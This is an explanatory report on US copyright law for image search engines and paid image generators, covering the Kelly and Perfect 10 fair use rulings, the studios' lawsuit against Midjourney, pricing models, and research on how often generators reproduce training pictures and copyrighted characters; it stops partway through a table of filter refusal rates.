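# Copyright liability of image search engines and paid image generators

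## The two services, how they earn money, and the copyright rules they meet

An image search engine indexes pictures on other people's websites, shows small copies of them in reply to a query, and links each copy to the page it came from. Google Images is the best known. An image generator produces a new image from a user's written request, called a prompt. It does this by running a trained model, a very large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted by processing existing pictures. Midjourney, a California company that sells subscriptions, runs one of the best-known generators.

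Image search engines and paid image generators both copy enormous numbers of pictures, mostly without asking the owners. United States courts have held that an image search engine may store and show small copies without permission. A group of film studios is now suing the image generator Midjourney in federal court in California. Much of the argument over generators is about whether the reasoning that protected search engines also applies to them.

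Image search engines and image generators differ in what they do and how they earn money, and people who argue about their copyright liability often confuse the two differences. A search engine points to pictures that exist elsewhere, while a generator makes pictures. Search engines have mostly sold advertising, while generators mostly charge subscribers. Either service can run on advertising or subscriptions, so a court that objects to what a service does has not necessarily objected to how it earns its money, or the reverse.

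To see how the two services differ in function, suppose a photographer takes a picture of a heron and posts it on her own website.

### The heron in a search engine

Strictly speaking, her webpage consists of text and instructions in HTML, the web's markup language, and contains no picture. The instructions give the address where the picture is stored, on her computer or someone else's. Ikuta (2007), in *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Amazon*, the leading appeals court opinion on image search, began with this fact, and much of the law depends on it.

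Google's software visits websites automatically (crawling), reads the addresses in their image elements and fetches the heron. That is Google's first copy. From it the software makes a thumbnail, a reduced, lower-resolution version, which Google keeps on its own servers. Google's current guidance for website owners describes a thumbnail "generated at crawl time", so this copy exists before anyone has searched for herons. The guidance also asks sites to use one consistent address per picture so that Google can cache the file and reuse it, which suggests that Google holds on to fetched pictures for a while. (The cache that Ikuta described in 2007 held the text of webpages and no images, though it may not be the same cache.)

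The software then records the picture in an index. In 2007 Google could not recognise what a picture showed and matched queries to the surrounding text. Today Google combines the page's text, the written description in the page's code and computer vision, which analyses the picture itself. In this one respect, search has moved somewhat closer to what a generator's training does.

When a user types "grey heron", Google searches the index and returns a page of thumbnails. Google stores and transmits these small copies.

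In the service that Ikuta examined, clicking a thumbnail opened a window in two parts. The upper part came from Google. The lower part showed the full-size picture, which the user's browser fetched from the photographer's computer at an address given in Google's page. This is called in-line linking. Google neither stored nor sent the full-size file, although the two parts looked like one page on the screen. The user's computer saved a copy of the picture in its browser cache.

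Google still links in-line to pictures on other websites, but a site can block this by checking which page each request came from and sending an empty reply if the page belongs to Google. Google then shows only the thumbnail. A site can also keep a picture out of the results, or supply rights information that makes the picture eligible for a "Licensable" badge, as Google explains in its guidance on image metadata.

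These controls belong to the website's operator, who may not be the photographer. Perfect 10, which published nude photographs and brought the 2007 case, kept its pictures behind a password, and Google did not index them there. Other websites had republished the pictures without permission, and Google's crawler found those copies.

### The heron in an image generator

Outsiders know less about generators. Midjourney has not disclosed the details of its training, and much of the public record comes from two court filings, Disney and Universal's *Complaint* (2025) and the reply, Midjourney (2025). The reply is useful evidence because a defendant has to respond to each numbered allegation, and several of Midjourney's responses are plain admissions.

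Midjourney starts by collecting material. Disney and Universal alleged that it used bots, scrapers and web crawlers to download material from the internet and other sources. Midjourney admitted this but said it did not know whether the studios' works were included. It says its training material consists of billions of publicly available images, each with a text description. If the crawler reached the photographer's site, Midjourney stored a copy of the heron photograph.

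Midjourney then cleaned the collection by filtering it and converting what remained to a common technical format. The studios alleged that this step necessarily produces further copies. Midjourney admitted this too, again without conceding that the studios' works were among those copied.

Eichner (2023), in *The Copyright Implications of Generative AI*, classifies Midjourney as a latent diffusion model. These models are trained roughly as follows. The computer compresses an image, such as one of a heron, into a smaller numerical form and adds random noise in small steps until nothing recognisable remains. A neural network called a noise predictor estimates how much noise each step added, and the computer adjusts the network's numbers to make the estimates more accurate. The image's text description guides the estimates, so the network learns to associate the word "heron" with certain shapes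 and colours. After many repetitions over a vast collection of images, the network can produce a picture by starting with pure noise and removing it.

Midjourney disagrees with Disney and Universal about whether its trained model contains copies of the images used to train it. Midjourney says the model encodes statistical relationships between words and visual features and does not retrieve images from storage. Disney and Universal argue that the model embodies copies of their works because it can produce their characters on request. The disagreement is partly about engineering and partly about what "copy" means in the copyright statute.

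Midjourney also seems to have kept its training copies after training. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) reports that a judge signed an order on 29 September 2026 requiring Midjourney to identify every location that holds the image and video data behind versions 4 through 8 of its image model and its video model. Midjourney must then transfer a complete copy to cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control, including captions, metadata and any embedding vectors it kept (lists of numbers that represent a picture or a text). The order would make little sense if Midjourney had discarded the collections after use.

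Midjourney sells software as a service, so when a subscriber types "grey heron at dawn", the model runs on the company's computers and the subscriber receives only the result. The model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt, until a picture appears. This takes about a minute of work by a graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that does the arithmetic. Different starting noise gives a different heron, so one prompt can yield many images. Midjourney shows the output to the subscriber, who can download it, and displays many outputs on Explore, a searchable page of its website.

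The output may resemble the photographer's heron photo closely, faintly or not at all. It has no source page, so it doesn't link to her website.

| Step | Copy of the heron? | Who makes or sends it | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: crawl | Yes | Google | Google's computers, perhaps briefly |
| Search: thumbnail | Yes, reduced | Google | Google's servers |
| Search: results page | Yes, reduced | Google | The user's browser |
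| Search: click | Yes, full size | The photographer's site, at the browser's request | The user's computer |
| Generator: collection | Yes | Midjourney | Midjourney's storage |
| Generator: cleaning | Yes | Midjourney | Midjourney's storage |
| Generator: training | Compressed and noisy versions; the finished model is in dispute | Midjourney | Midjourney's computers |
| Generator: output | Depends on resemblance | In dispute: Midjourney or the user | Midjourney's computers |
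| Generator: delivery | Depends on resemblance | Midjourney | The user's device; often the Explore page |

The source site supplies the only large copy that an image search user sees, while a generator's operator supplies every file its users see.

### How the services earn money

Search engines earn money from advertising. Companies pay, usually by the click, to appear beside the results, and searching is free. Google also places advertisements on other websites through its AdSense programme and shares the revenue with the sites' owners. An owner registers and adds code to the site's pages, and Google's software picks advertisements to suit the content. A site that has republished the heron image without permission can join like any other, and Google then earns money from a page that its own search results may link to.

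In 2007 Google earned revenue from advertising and also from an agreement with Amazon, which passed its users' queries to Google. Google sent the results directly to those users. So the founding American case on image search already involved a search engine that supplied its results to another business for money. The subscription business in the case was Perfect 10, which charged a monthly fee for access to its pictures.

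Midjourney charges by the month. The software directory page *Midjourney Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives* lists four plans, with prices checked in October 2026: Basic at $10, Standard at $30, Pro at $60 and Mega at $120. The studios' 2025 complaint gives the same range. Customers who pay annually save about a fifth, which brings Basic down to $8 a month.

Higher tiers include more computing time, so subscribers can generate more images, more quickly. Basic includes 3.3 hours of "fast" GPU time a month, enough for roughly 200 images at about five cents each. Standard includes 15 fast hours and Pro 30, and an image costs a little over three cents on either plan. From Standard upwards, subscribers can also generate without limit in a slower "relaxed" mode, where a job may wait up to ten minutes in a queue. Pro and Mega add Stealth Mode, which keeps a subscriber's generations private. At the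 time of the complaint, any subscriber could buy extra fast time at $4 an hour.

None of these prices depends on what the picture shows, so a picture of a superhero costs the same as one of a heron. Sacra, an investor research site, concludes in *Midjourney subscription model sells GPU time* that customers are buying access to processors. That description would suit Midjourney, since a company that rents out machine time looks more like a toolmaker than a seller of pictures. Disney and Universal instead compare the service to a vending machine. The $10 price is consistent with both descriptions, so the price list alone will not settle which is right.

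Midjourney admitted that its revenue passed $200 million in 2023 and that it had nearly 21 million users by September 2024. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* repeats the studios' figure of $300 million in revenue for 2024, which Midjourney denies.

OpenArt, a rival of Midjourney, sells credits and shows users how many each use will take, which depends on the model. OpenAI includes image generation in its general assistant, ChatGPT, and Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI adds $500(!) Pro subscription, nerfs its existing $200 tier*, reported a new top plan at $500. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Pricing Cheat Sheet*, compared 17 chat, image, video and voice services and found prices ranging from free to more than $200 a month. Developers can also buy access to someone else's generator through a programming interface (API), which lets their own product send requests to it. Providers usually bill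 for this access by use. This arrangement puts a second company between the user and the generator, as with Amazon and Google in 2007.

An image generator can earn money from advertising, as search engines do, or from subscriptions, depending on who is using it. SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) describes plans that combine the company's chatbot, Grok, which generates images and video, with its social network, X, which carries advertisements. A free plan gives limited daily access to Grok along with the standard version of X. For $8 a month users get more of Grok and see fewer advertisements, a $30 plan offers more still, and the higher tiers remove advertisements from the timeline. A generator can also include a small image search engine, as Midjourney does with Explore, which lets people search pictures that its users have already generated.

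### The copyright rules

Copyright protects the way an author has expressed something and leaves the subject free. Anyone may photograph a heron. The photographer's rights cover her own picture, with its particular framing, light and moment, and the Copyright Act reserves certain acts to her as its owner. Four of them matter here:

- Reproduction: making copies of the picture. Thumbnails and training copies both raise this right.
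- Adaptation: making a new work from the old one, such as a painting from the photograph. The statute's term for the result is a derivative work.
- Distribution: passing copies to the public by sale, rental, lending or other transfer.
- Public display: showing the picture to the public, including on a website.

Anyone who does one of these things without permission or a defence is a direct infringer. According to Ikuta, a claimant must prove ownership and show that the defendant violated at least one exclusive right. Courts generally also look for volitional conduct, meaning that the defendant's own act must cause the copy to be made. This is easy to show for a thumbnail or a training copy, because the company's own software collects the pictures. It is harder to show for an output, because it appears only after a user asks for it.

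Secondary liability makes one party liable for another's infringement, so it requires that someone infringed directly. One form, vicarious infringement, applies to a party that could have stopped the infringement and profited directly from it. The other, contributory infringement, applies to a party that intentionally brings the infringement about. Brooklyn Law School gives the older, broader test for contributory infringement, which required only that the party know of the infringement and contribute materially to it. In March 2026 the Supreme Court limited secondary liability for internet service providers. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, Midjourney wants the ruling to narrow the studios' case, and the studios reply that it still allows claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement. In mid-October PayAuthors listed Midjourney's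 motion as still pending.

A defendant who has copied can still win by proving fair use, and the burden of proof is the defendant's. Courts weigh four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Courts ask here whether the use is transformative, which means that it has a further purpose or different character from the original's.
2. The nature of the original work. Creative works get more protection than factual ones.
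3. How much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part was.
4. The effect on the market for the original or on its value.

Courts have no formula for combining the factors, and the same company can win on one act of copying and lose on another. A separate statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, limits online providers' liability for certain activities, including helping users find information, as search engines do.

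Revenue is an explicit part of only two of these tests: the first fair use factor, which asks about commercial purpose, and vicarious infringement, which requires a financial benefit. It may also matter to the fourth factor if paying customers would otherwise have bought or licensed the original. Direct infringement doesn't require revenue, so a service that copies the heron can be liable whether it gives the result away or charges $120 a month.

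## Why United States courts allowed image search

American law on image search comes mostly from two California lawsuits, one by a photographer and one by a publisher of photographs. Both reached the same federal appeals court. Neither search company denied that it had made and shown small copies of the pictures without permission. The court allowed these thumbnails as fair use, a defence that depended on how the two search engines worked and on what the evidence showed.

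### The two lawsuits

The first lawsuit led to the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Kelly v. Arriba Soft Corporation* (2003). Leslie Kelly photographed the American West, and his pictures drew visitors to his website, where he sold advertising space, books and travel packages. Arriba Soft ran a search engine that displayed its results as small pictures, which was unusual at the time. Its crawler downloaded full-size images to Arriba's server, made thumbnails from them and then deleted the full-size files. In January 1999 it copied 35 of Kelly's photographs.

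When Kelly objected, Arriba deleted the thumbnails that came from his own sites and stopped crawling those sites. He then sued and identified more of his pictures, which Arriba had taken from other people's sites. Arriba deleted those thumbnails and stopped crawling those sites too. The judges mentioned these removals as background but did not rely on them in their fair use reasoning.

The trial judge ruled for Arriba on summary judgment, meaning without a trial, because the facts that mattered were not in dispute. For that purpose Arriba conceded a prima facie case of infringement over the thumbnails: Kelly had shown enough to win unless Arriba could prove a defence. The appeals judges agreed that the thumbnails were fair use. They did not decide whether Arriba could also show Kelly's full-size pictures by in-line linking, since neither side had asked for judgment on that. (In an earlier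 opinion, from February 2002, the court had held that this did infringe. It withdrew that opinion when it issued the new one in July 2003.)

The second lawsuit was Perfect 10's case against Google and Amazon. Judge Howard Matz of the Central District of California heard it first, in *Perfect 10 v. Google, Inc.* (2006). Perfect 10 had spent about $12 million photographing more than 800 models. It sold the pictures in a magazine at $7.99 an issue and on a website at $25.50 a month. In early 2005, shortly after suing Google, it licensed a British company, Fonestarz Media, to sell small versions for mobile phones, and Fonestarz sold about 6,000 a month.

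Perfect 10 asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops a defendant's conduct until trial. To get one, a claimant must generally show that it will probably win. Matz held that Google's thumbnails probably infringed and that fair use would probably not excuse them. He also held that Google's links to full-size pictures on other sites probably did not infringe directly. In 2007 Ikuta and two colleagues reversed Matz on the thumbnails and cancelled that part of the injunction.

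Matz had required Perfect 10 to show that Google's fair use defence would fail. On appeal, Ikuta held that Google had the burden of showing that the defence was likely to succeed, because Google would have to prove it at trial. Google met that burden for the thumbnails.

The ruling was preliminary. Ikuta wrote at one point that Google's thumbnails are a fair use, and a little later that the defence was likely to succeed at trial. Only the second statement fits the stage the case had reached. Dorf (2007), in *Google Wins the Right to Display Thumbnails and to "Frame" Copyrighted Material*, pointed out that there had been no trial and that new evidence could change any of the court's determinations. *Kelly* is firmer on fair use, because the judges there decided the question on settled facts.

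### The copying that fair use excused

Under the Copyright Act, displaying a work means showing a copy of it, and a picture file stored on a computer is a copy. Google did not dispute that it stored the thumbnails and sent them to users. Ikuta held that this was enough for a prima facie case that Google directly infringed Perfect 10's display right.

The server test distinguished full-size pictures from thumbnails because Google held no copy of the full-size ones. A search company can therefore say that it does not copy a full-size picture on someone else's site, but it cannot say this about a thumbnail. Seager and Silverman (2007), in *9th Circuit Finds Google Not Liable for Copyright Infringement*, likewise told their law firm's clients that Google's copying of thumbnails was unauthorised but protected by fair use.

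Arriba had also made a temporary full-size copy of each photograph. The *Kelly* judges treated making the thumbnails and using them in search as a single act, and found that act fair. This seems to cover the temporary copy, though they did not discuss it separately. The ruling gives some support to a company that makes internal copies no customer sees. But the judges excused the copying because of what the thumbnails were for, so such a company would still have to defend its final product.

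### How the judges weighed the four factors

Three rulings applied the same four factors to nearly the same technology.

| Factor | Ninth Circuit, *Kelly*, 2003 | Central District of California, 2006 | Ikuta, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Favours Arriba | Slightly favours Perfect 10 | Heavily favours Google |
| Nature of the work | Slightly favours Kelly | Slightly favours Perfect 10 | Slightly favours Perfect 10 |
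| Amount taken | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Effect on the market | Favours Arriba | Slightly favours Perfect 10 | Neither |
| Result | Fair use | Probably not fair use | Probably fair use |

Google won in 2007 with only one fair use factor, the purpose of the use, in its favor. Judges Matz and Ikuta disagreed about purpose and market, and both disagreements came from phone downloads and advertising money.

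**Purpose.** Kelly argued that Arriba's use was not transformative because it had reproduced his photographs exactly and added nothing. The Ninth Circuit answered that an exact copy can be transformative if it serves a different function. Converting a music CD to MP3 files is not transformative, because the music is still used for entertainment. In an earlier case, a newspaper's use of an unaltered photograph from a model's portfolio was transformative because the newspaper printed it as news. Arriba's thumbnails were also transformative because they helped people find pictures and the sites they came from, whereas Kelly's photographs offered an aesthetic experience.

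The judges also considered what users could do with the copies, regardless of what the company intended. They discussed a service that relayed radio broadcasts over telephone lines. Its operator meant it for advertisers and stations that wanted to check what had aired, but subscribers could also listen for entertainment, so the relay could serve the same purpose as the broadcast. Arriba's thumbnails avoided this problem because they were low-resolution and blurred when enlarged. A generator's output is usually large and sharp enough to hang on a wall, so this part of the reasoning will be a problem for an operator who relies on *Kelly*.

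Ikuta followed *Kelly* and wrote that a search engine turns a picture into "a pointer directing a user to a source of information", a phrase lawyers now quote. She suggested that a search engine may be more transformative than a parody, because it puts the picture to an entirely new use, while a parody usually entertains people just as the original does. She also gave weight to the public benefit, which Matz had acknowledged but not weighed against the commercial side of Google's use.

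In *Kelly*, the judges said that the thumbnails would guide users to Kelly's website. In *Perfect 10*, the thumbnails at issue led to sites that had republished the pictures illegally, but Ikuta still called the use highly transformative. On her reasoning, a thumbnail has to direct users to a source of information, but that source need not belong to the copyright owner.

However, making pictures searchable is not enough by itself to establish fair use. The U.S. Copyright Office summarizes a later case in which the property company Zillow had tagged photographs so that users of its website could search them. The judges held that this was not fair use and distinguished it from the earlier search engine cases, which had involved thumbnails and snippets.

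**Nature of the work.** Kelly's and Perfect 10's photographs were creative, but they had already been published, so this factor counted only slightly against the search engines. Google argued that Perfect 10's pictures deserved less protection than Kelly's landscapes because the company boasted that it did not retouch its models. Ikuta saw no basis for protecting landscapes more than nudes. She also held that Perfect 10 had published its pictures when it put them online for paying subscribers, so they did not get the extra protection given to unpublished work.

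**Amount taken.** Arriba and Google both copied whole pictures, which normally weighs against fair use. The *Kelly* judges excused this because users need to recognise a picture to decide whether to follow the link, and part of a picture would be harder to recognise. Perfect 10 suggested that Google could describe its photographs in words, but Judge Matz rejected this because no description conveys a picture as quickly and accurately as a thumbnail. The amount a company may take therefore depends on its purpose, so a company that loses on the first factor (purpose) will probably find the third (amount) harder too.

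**Market.** All three rulings found that a thumbnail is a poor substitute for a full-size picture. Matz gave typical dimensions of 1,024 by 768 pixels for a full-size image and 150 by 112 for a thumbnail, which therefore has about 98% fewer pixels. The *Kelly* judges reasoned that anyone who wanted a good copy would still have to visit Kelly's site. Courts must also ask what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread, and the judges thought that thumbnails would still be a poor substitute if every search engine showed them.

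Perfect 10 had a better argument about small pictures, because Google's thumbnails were essentially the same size and quality as the pictures that Fonestarz sold for phones. Matz reasoned that people who can get a picture free are less likely to buy it, and found that the thumbnails probably harmed this market. Ikuta did not dispute his reasoning about buyers, but objected that he had not found that anyone had actually downloaded a thumbnail to a phone. She therefore considered the harm hypothetical and held that the factor favoured neither side. She also refused to presume harm merely because Google's use was commercial, since that presumption does not apply to a transformative use.

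Dorf thought that evidence of phone downloads could eventually upset this conclusion, and Seager and Silverman left open whether such evidence would have changed the result. It might not have, because Ikuta was weighing the downloads against a use she considered highly transformative, and she never said how many lost sales would have outweighed that use. But Perfect 10 lost this point because it lacked evidence, so a copyright owner who can show that customers took the free copy and stopped paying would start from a stronger position.

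### What the judges said about money

The *Kelly* judges accepted that Arriba ran its website for profit. They called its use of the photographs "more incidental and less exploitative" than ordinary commercial use because Arriba neither used Kelly's images to promote its website directly nor tried to profit by selling them. His pictures were among thousands in the database. The commercial nature of the use therefore weighed only slightly against Arriba. When the judges considered the effect on the market for Kelly's photographs, they added that Arriba did not sell or license its thumbnails.

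Arriba placed its own banner and advertisements around full-size pictures in the first half of 1999. The judges sent the part of the case about those pages back to the lower court, so *Kelly* does not settle whether a company may sell advertising around a full-size copy.

In *Perfect 10*, Matz found that Google benefited commercially from image search in two ways. First, image search brought more people to Google, which increased its advertising revenue. He thought this alone need not count heavily against Google, since Arriba's use had also been commercial. Second, Google could earn money through AdSense, its advertising programme for other people's websites. Perfect 10 had submitted screenshots of sites that showed its pictures without permission and apparently carried AdSense advertisements, so a thumbnail could lead a user to an infringing page on which Google earned money. Google replied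 that its rules barred AdSense advertisements from pages with images that appeared in its image results, but it offered no evidence of how far it enforced those rules.

Matz concluded that AdSense made Google's use "far more commercial" than Arriba's. He quoted Google's report for the second quarter of 2005, which put revenue from partner sites at $630 million, or 46% of the total. In a footnote he acknowledged that this figure included the partners' share and did not separate out the "much smaller amount" that came from infringing sites.

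Ikuta relied on the second weakness. She agreed that AdSense added a commercial dimension that was absent from *Kelly*, but Matz had not found it significant, and the $630 million was not evidence that it was. She then applied the Supreme Court's rule that the more transformative a use is, the less its commercial character matters. By the end of the passage, she called the commercial aspects of Google's search engine and website "minor."

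In both cases the judges seem to have cared most about how closely the income was tied to the copied pictures. Selling the pictures would have been the closest tie. Revenue from advertisements on infringing sites was more loosely tied, and the record did not show how much it was worth. Ikuta did not mention Google's income from Amazon when she weighed fair use, and she did not say that advertising revenue is harmless or better than subscription revenue. Neither search company charged the people who searched, so the judges had no occasion to consider a subscription. A subscription could be closely or loosely tied to the pictures, depending on what the subscriber is paying for.

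### Footnote 8 and the business of supplying film scenes

Perfect 10 also argued, more broadly, that a company that gives people access to infringing websites can never claim fair use. Ikuta rejected this in her eighth footnote, where she distinguished two cases that Perfect 10 had cited. In one, a games company had used false pretences to get a competitor's source code from the Copyright Office. The other was the Third Circuit's *Video Pipeline, Inc. v. Buena Vista Home Entertainment, Inc.* (2003).

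Video Pipeline supplied film trailers to websites that sold home videos. Its licence for Disney's trailers did not cover internet use, and Disney asked it to remove them from its online database. Video Pipeline complied, then replaced some of them with its own previews, which it made by copying about two minutes from each of at least 62 Disney films. About 25 online retailers, including Amazon and Yahoo, paid it by the megabyte to stream previews to their customers.

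The Third Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction against Video Pipeline's previews of Disney films. The use was commercial because Video Pipeline charged a fee, and it was not transformative because the previews served the same purpose as Disney's own trailers and involved no new creative work. The judges rejected Video Pipeline's comparison of its database to Arriba's search engine, because a search engine locates material on other people's websites, while Video Pipeline stored and showed its own unauthorised copies. The amount taken favoured Video Pipeline, since two minutes is a small part of a film that lasts an hour and a half or more. But the previews could replace Disney's trailers, and the retailers' payments helped show that there was a market for previews.

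Video Pipeline's fee counted against it twice, as evidence of commercial purpose and of a market that the copies could harm, even though the company charged by the megabyte regardless of the film. Midjourney prices its plans similarly, so its price structure alone is unlikely to protect it.

Ikuta wrote in a footnote that a business that provided film scenes without authorisation could not claim to benefit the public as Arriba's search engine did. She said the defendants in the two cited cases had intentionally misappropriated other people's works for commercial exploitation, while Google ran a comprehensive search engine that "only incidentally indexes infringing websites". She treated both cases as applying a general rule that anyone claiming fair use must act in good faith. This is a rather loose reading of *Video Pipeline*, since the Third Circuit decided the question by applying the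 four factors.

Film studios will naturally compare an image generator to Video Pipeline, but the footnote helps them less than it may seem to. Ikuta used it to explain why Google could raise fair use at all. It combines what Video Pipeline did (supplying the scenes themselves), how it earned money and what it intended, and Ikuta did not say which of these mattered most. A generator that sells subscriptions charges for its service, as Video Pipeline did, but whether it also supplies other people's scenes depends on its output.

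### The conditions behind the rulings

Neither appeal ruling says which facts the defence could have done without. These are the ones the judges relied on, and a company that wants the same protection can check itself against them:

1. The copy had a different function from the original. People looked at the photographs for entertainment or aesthetic pleasure, and used the thumbnails to find things.
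2. The copy pointed to a source. In *Kelly* this could be the photographer's own site, but in *Perfect 10* it was an infringing one.
3. The copy was a poor substitute for the full-size original, because it blurred when enlarged.
4. The company took no more than its purpose required. Users needed the whole picture in order to recognise it.
5. The owner had already published the work. This reduced the weight of the second factor but did not turn it in the company's favour.
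6. Nobody had proved lost sales. In *Kelly* the judges found no harm to the market at all, while in *Perfect 10* there was a market for small copies but no finding that anyone had used Google's thumbnails in place of paid ones.
7. The money was only loosely connected to the copied pictures. Arriba neither sold Kelly's images nor used them directly to promote itself, and nobody had shown that Google earned a significant amount from infringing sites.
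8. The service was of great benefit to the public, and any infringing material in it was incidental. Neither company had built its business on supplying a particular owner's works.

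## How often image generators reproduce protected pictures

A thumbnail in a search result is always a copy of someone's picture, so the judges in *Kelly* and *Perfect 10* never had to ask how often a search engine copied. A generator's output is only sometimes a copy, and how often this happens matters when comparing generators with search engines, for example in deciding whether infringing material is only incidental to the service, as Ikuta thought it was for Google.

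How often generators reproduce protected pictures depends on what counts as reproduction. A generator can return a near-copy of a particular picture, such as the photographer's heron with the same framing and light. It can also draw a recognisable character, such as Mario, in a pose that no existing picture shows, or imitate an artist's style while drawing something the artist never drew. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) treats these as points on a spectrum that starts at pixel-level duplication. Copyright covers the near-copy and usually the character, but a style as such is generally free for anyone to use. Characters are the harder problem for generators because copyright protects them somewhat abstractly. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) points out that this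 makes it easier for an output to infringe.

### Near-copies of training pictures

If the same picture appears repeatedly with the same caption during training, the network can reduce its error at removing noise by rebuilding that picture whenever it receives the caption. Researchers call this memorisation. It can't happen to most pictures, because a model has too little room to store them. Stable Diffusion, a generator that anyone can download, has 890 million adjustable numbers, and *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) puts the generator's training set at 160 million pictures. That is between five and six numbers per picture, while a single picture at the size generated in the study has 786,432 colour values.

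Nasr and colleagues looked for the exceptions. They took the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in the training set, used the captions as prompts, and generated 500 images for each, or 175 million in all. Each image started from different noise and should have come out different, so they suspected memorisation when at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical. They then compared the suspects with the training pictures, using the distance

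$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are matching colour values in the two pictures and $d$ is the number of values. The result runs from 0 to 1. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG shifts it by about 0.02, and they counted anything up to 0.15 as a near-copy. Ninety-four pictures qualified, and adding near-copies that they recognised by eye brought the total to 109, or about one caption in 3,200. More than a third of the 109 carried a copyright notice that restricted their use.

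This definition is strict. When Nasr and colleagues asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, they got a recognisable picture of him but did not count it, because it did not closely match any training picture.

Duplication makes memorisation much more likely. Most of the extracted pictures appeared at least 100 times in the training set, although the search targeted duplicates and would have missed others. Nasr and colleagues also tested Imagen, a larger Google model, and extracted 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated pictures. They concluded that Imagen memorises more, though part of the gap may come from testing only the most duplicated pictures. Imagen also reproduced three of 500 unusual pictures that appeared only once in its training data, so duplication isn't necessary. The same test on 10,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion's training data found no copies.

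In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) looked for looser copying, including a copied sofa or background in an otherwise new image. They drew 9,000 random captions from Stable Diffusion's training data, generated an image from each, and searched 12 million training pictures for matches. About 170 outputs (1.88%) passed their similarity threshold, and copying was common among those. None of the 9,000 matched the picture whose caption had produced it. The copying came from stock phrases. For example, adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced one particular sofa about a fifth of the time.

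The 1.88% figure could be too low, because the 12 million pictures were less than 0.6% of the model's training data. It could also be too high for ordinary use, because training captions contain more of these phrases than most people would type. Somepalli and colleagues noted that there is no standard sample of typical prompts to correct for this.

Somepalli and colleagues also trained small models on photographs of faces. With 300 photographs the model copied blatantly, with 3,000 it copied occasionally, and with the full collection it produced similar faces but no exact copies. Small collections are unlikely to contain duplicates, so duplication cannot be the whole explanation. They suspected that a mixture of text captions, uneven repetition of training images and long training causes copying.

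Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, showed that a user can trigger this kind of copying by accident. Online shops often paste many designs onto one product photograph, so the same shirt or rug appears all over the web with small changes. They combined 108 shop phrases, such as "area rug", with plain words such as "floral" or "blue", and generated 11,400 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the 108 phrases, 43 produced at least one copied product photograph, and they identified 67 copied photographs in total. "Blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced the face of a real person. In a database of real users' prompts, they also found "Walter White wall mural", which produced an image with elements copied from an existing one.

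Exact copies seem to be getting rarer. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) notes that they are much less common in newer models, whose makers removed duplicates before training. Its tests of Stable Diffusion 2.0 therefore cover only copied templates, like the shop photographs. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) describes an audit of the older versions 1.4 and 1.5, in which 1,826 prompts known to trigger memorisation produced pixel-level copies of only 5 and 10 pictures respectively. However, a separate statistical test found memorisation in 35 of 61 pictures for version 1.5.

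Apart from the Imagen test and the small models that Somepalli and colleagues trained, all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion, because its training pictures are public and outsiders can check outputs against them. Nobody outside Midjourney has been able to make this comparison for its models, though the September 2026 order that Midjourney copy its image data for the studios' lawyers might make it possible.

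### Characters

*Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, published in January 2024 by the AI researcher Gary Marcus and the film concept artist Reid Southen, describes tests of Midjourney's version 6. Short prompts that named a film produced images nearly identical to shots from it. Prompts that named no film or character still produced Darth Vader and other Star Wars figures. The single word "screencap", with only routine settings added, produced images that closely resembled film frames. OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which Marcus and Southen used through Microsoft's Bing, also produced well-known characters from indirect prompts such as "animated toys".

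In two weeks of testing Midjourney, Gary Marcus and Reid Southen found hundreds of recognisable characters in its images. They did not report how many prompts failed, so their examples show that copying happens but not how often. Midjourney banned Southen's account after he reported his first results, which may be one reason why independent measurements of its copying are scarce.

The same month, *Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader smoking pot*, a Tom's Hardware article, tested six services. Only ChatGPT refused to draw Mickey Mouse, Bugs Bunny and Darth Vader by name, and it still drew Mario when asked for a "video game plumber". Bing drew all three using the same DALL-E 3 model, so the difference came from the controls around the model. Price did not explain how strict a service was. ChatGPT's image feature required a $20 monthly plan and was the strictest, Bing was free and drew what it was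 asked to, and Midjourney, from $10 a month, was the most permissive.

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often an open model, Playground v2.5, drew 50 popular characters on request. Another AI model judged whether each character appeared, with about 82% accuracy. Playground drew about 60% of the characters when the prompt named them and about 48% when it gave a 60-word description without the name. The most effective descriptive words were those that appeared most often beside the character's name in the captions of a large public training collection. Five of these words worked nearly as well as the full description.

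*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent measurement. In March 2026 the study ran 1,809 prompts for 201 characters, celebrities and company logos through 14 models. Recognisable material appeared in about 50% of attempts that named it and in 27–28% of attempts that only described it. More famous subjects appeared 1.7 times as often as less famous ones, so a studio is at greater risk from a generator than an unknown photographer is.

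These figures probably overstate the copyright problem. They include celebrities' faces and logos, which mainly involve rights other than copyright. In trials, the automatic detector was right about two-thirds of the time and tended to flag protected material where there was none. The researchers also work for Sony, which owns characters of its own. But even if the true rates were half as high, they would be far above any found in the studies of near-copies. The 14 models did not include Midjourney.

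### How well the filters work

A generator's operator can refuse a prompt, rewrite it, or inspect the finished image before delivering it. Hoag and colleagues recorded how often each company's system refused. The three open models, which they ran on their own computers, never refused a prompt.

| Model | Operator | Prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Image Core, Stable Image Ultra, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Stability AI | 1% each |
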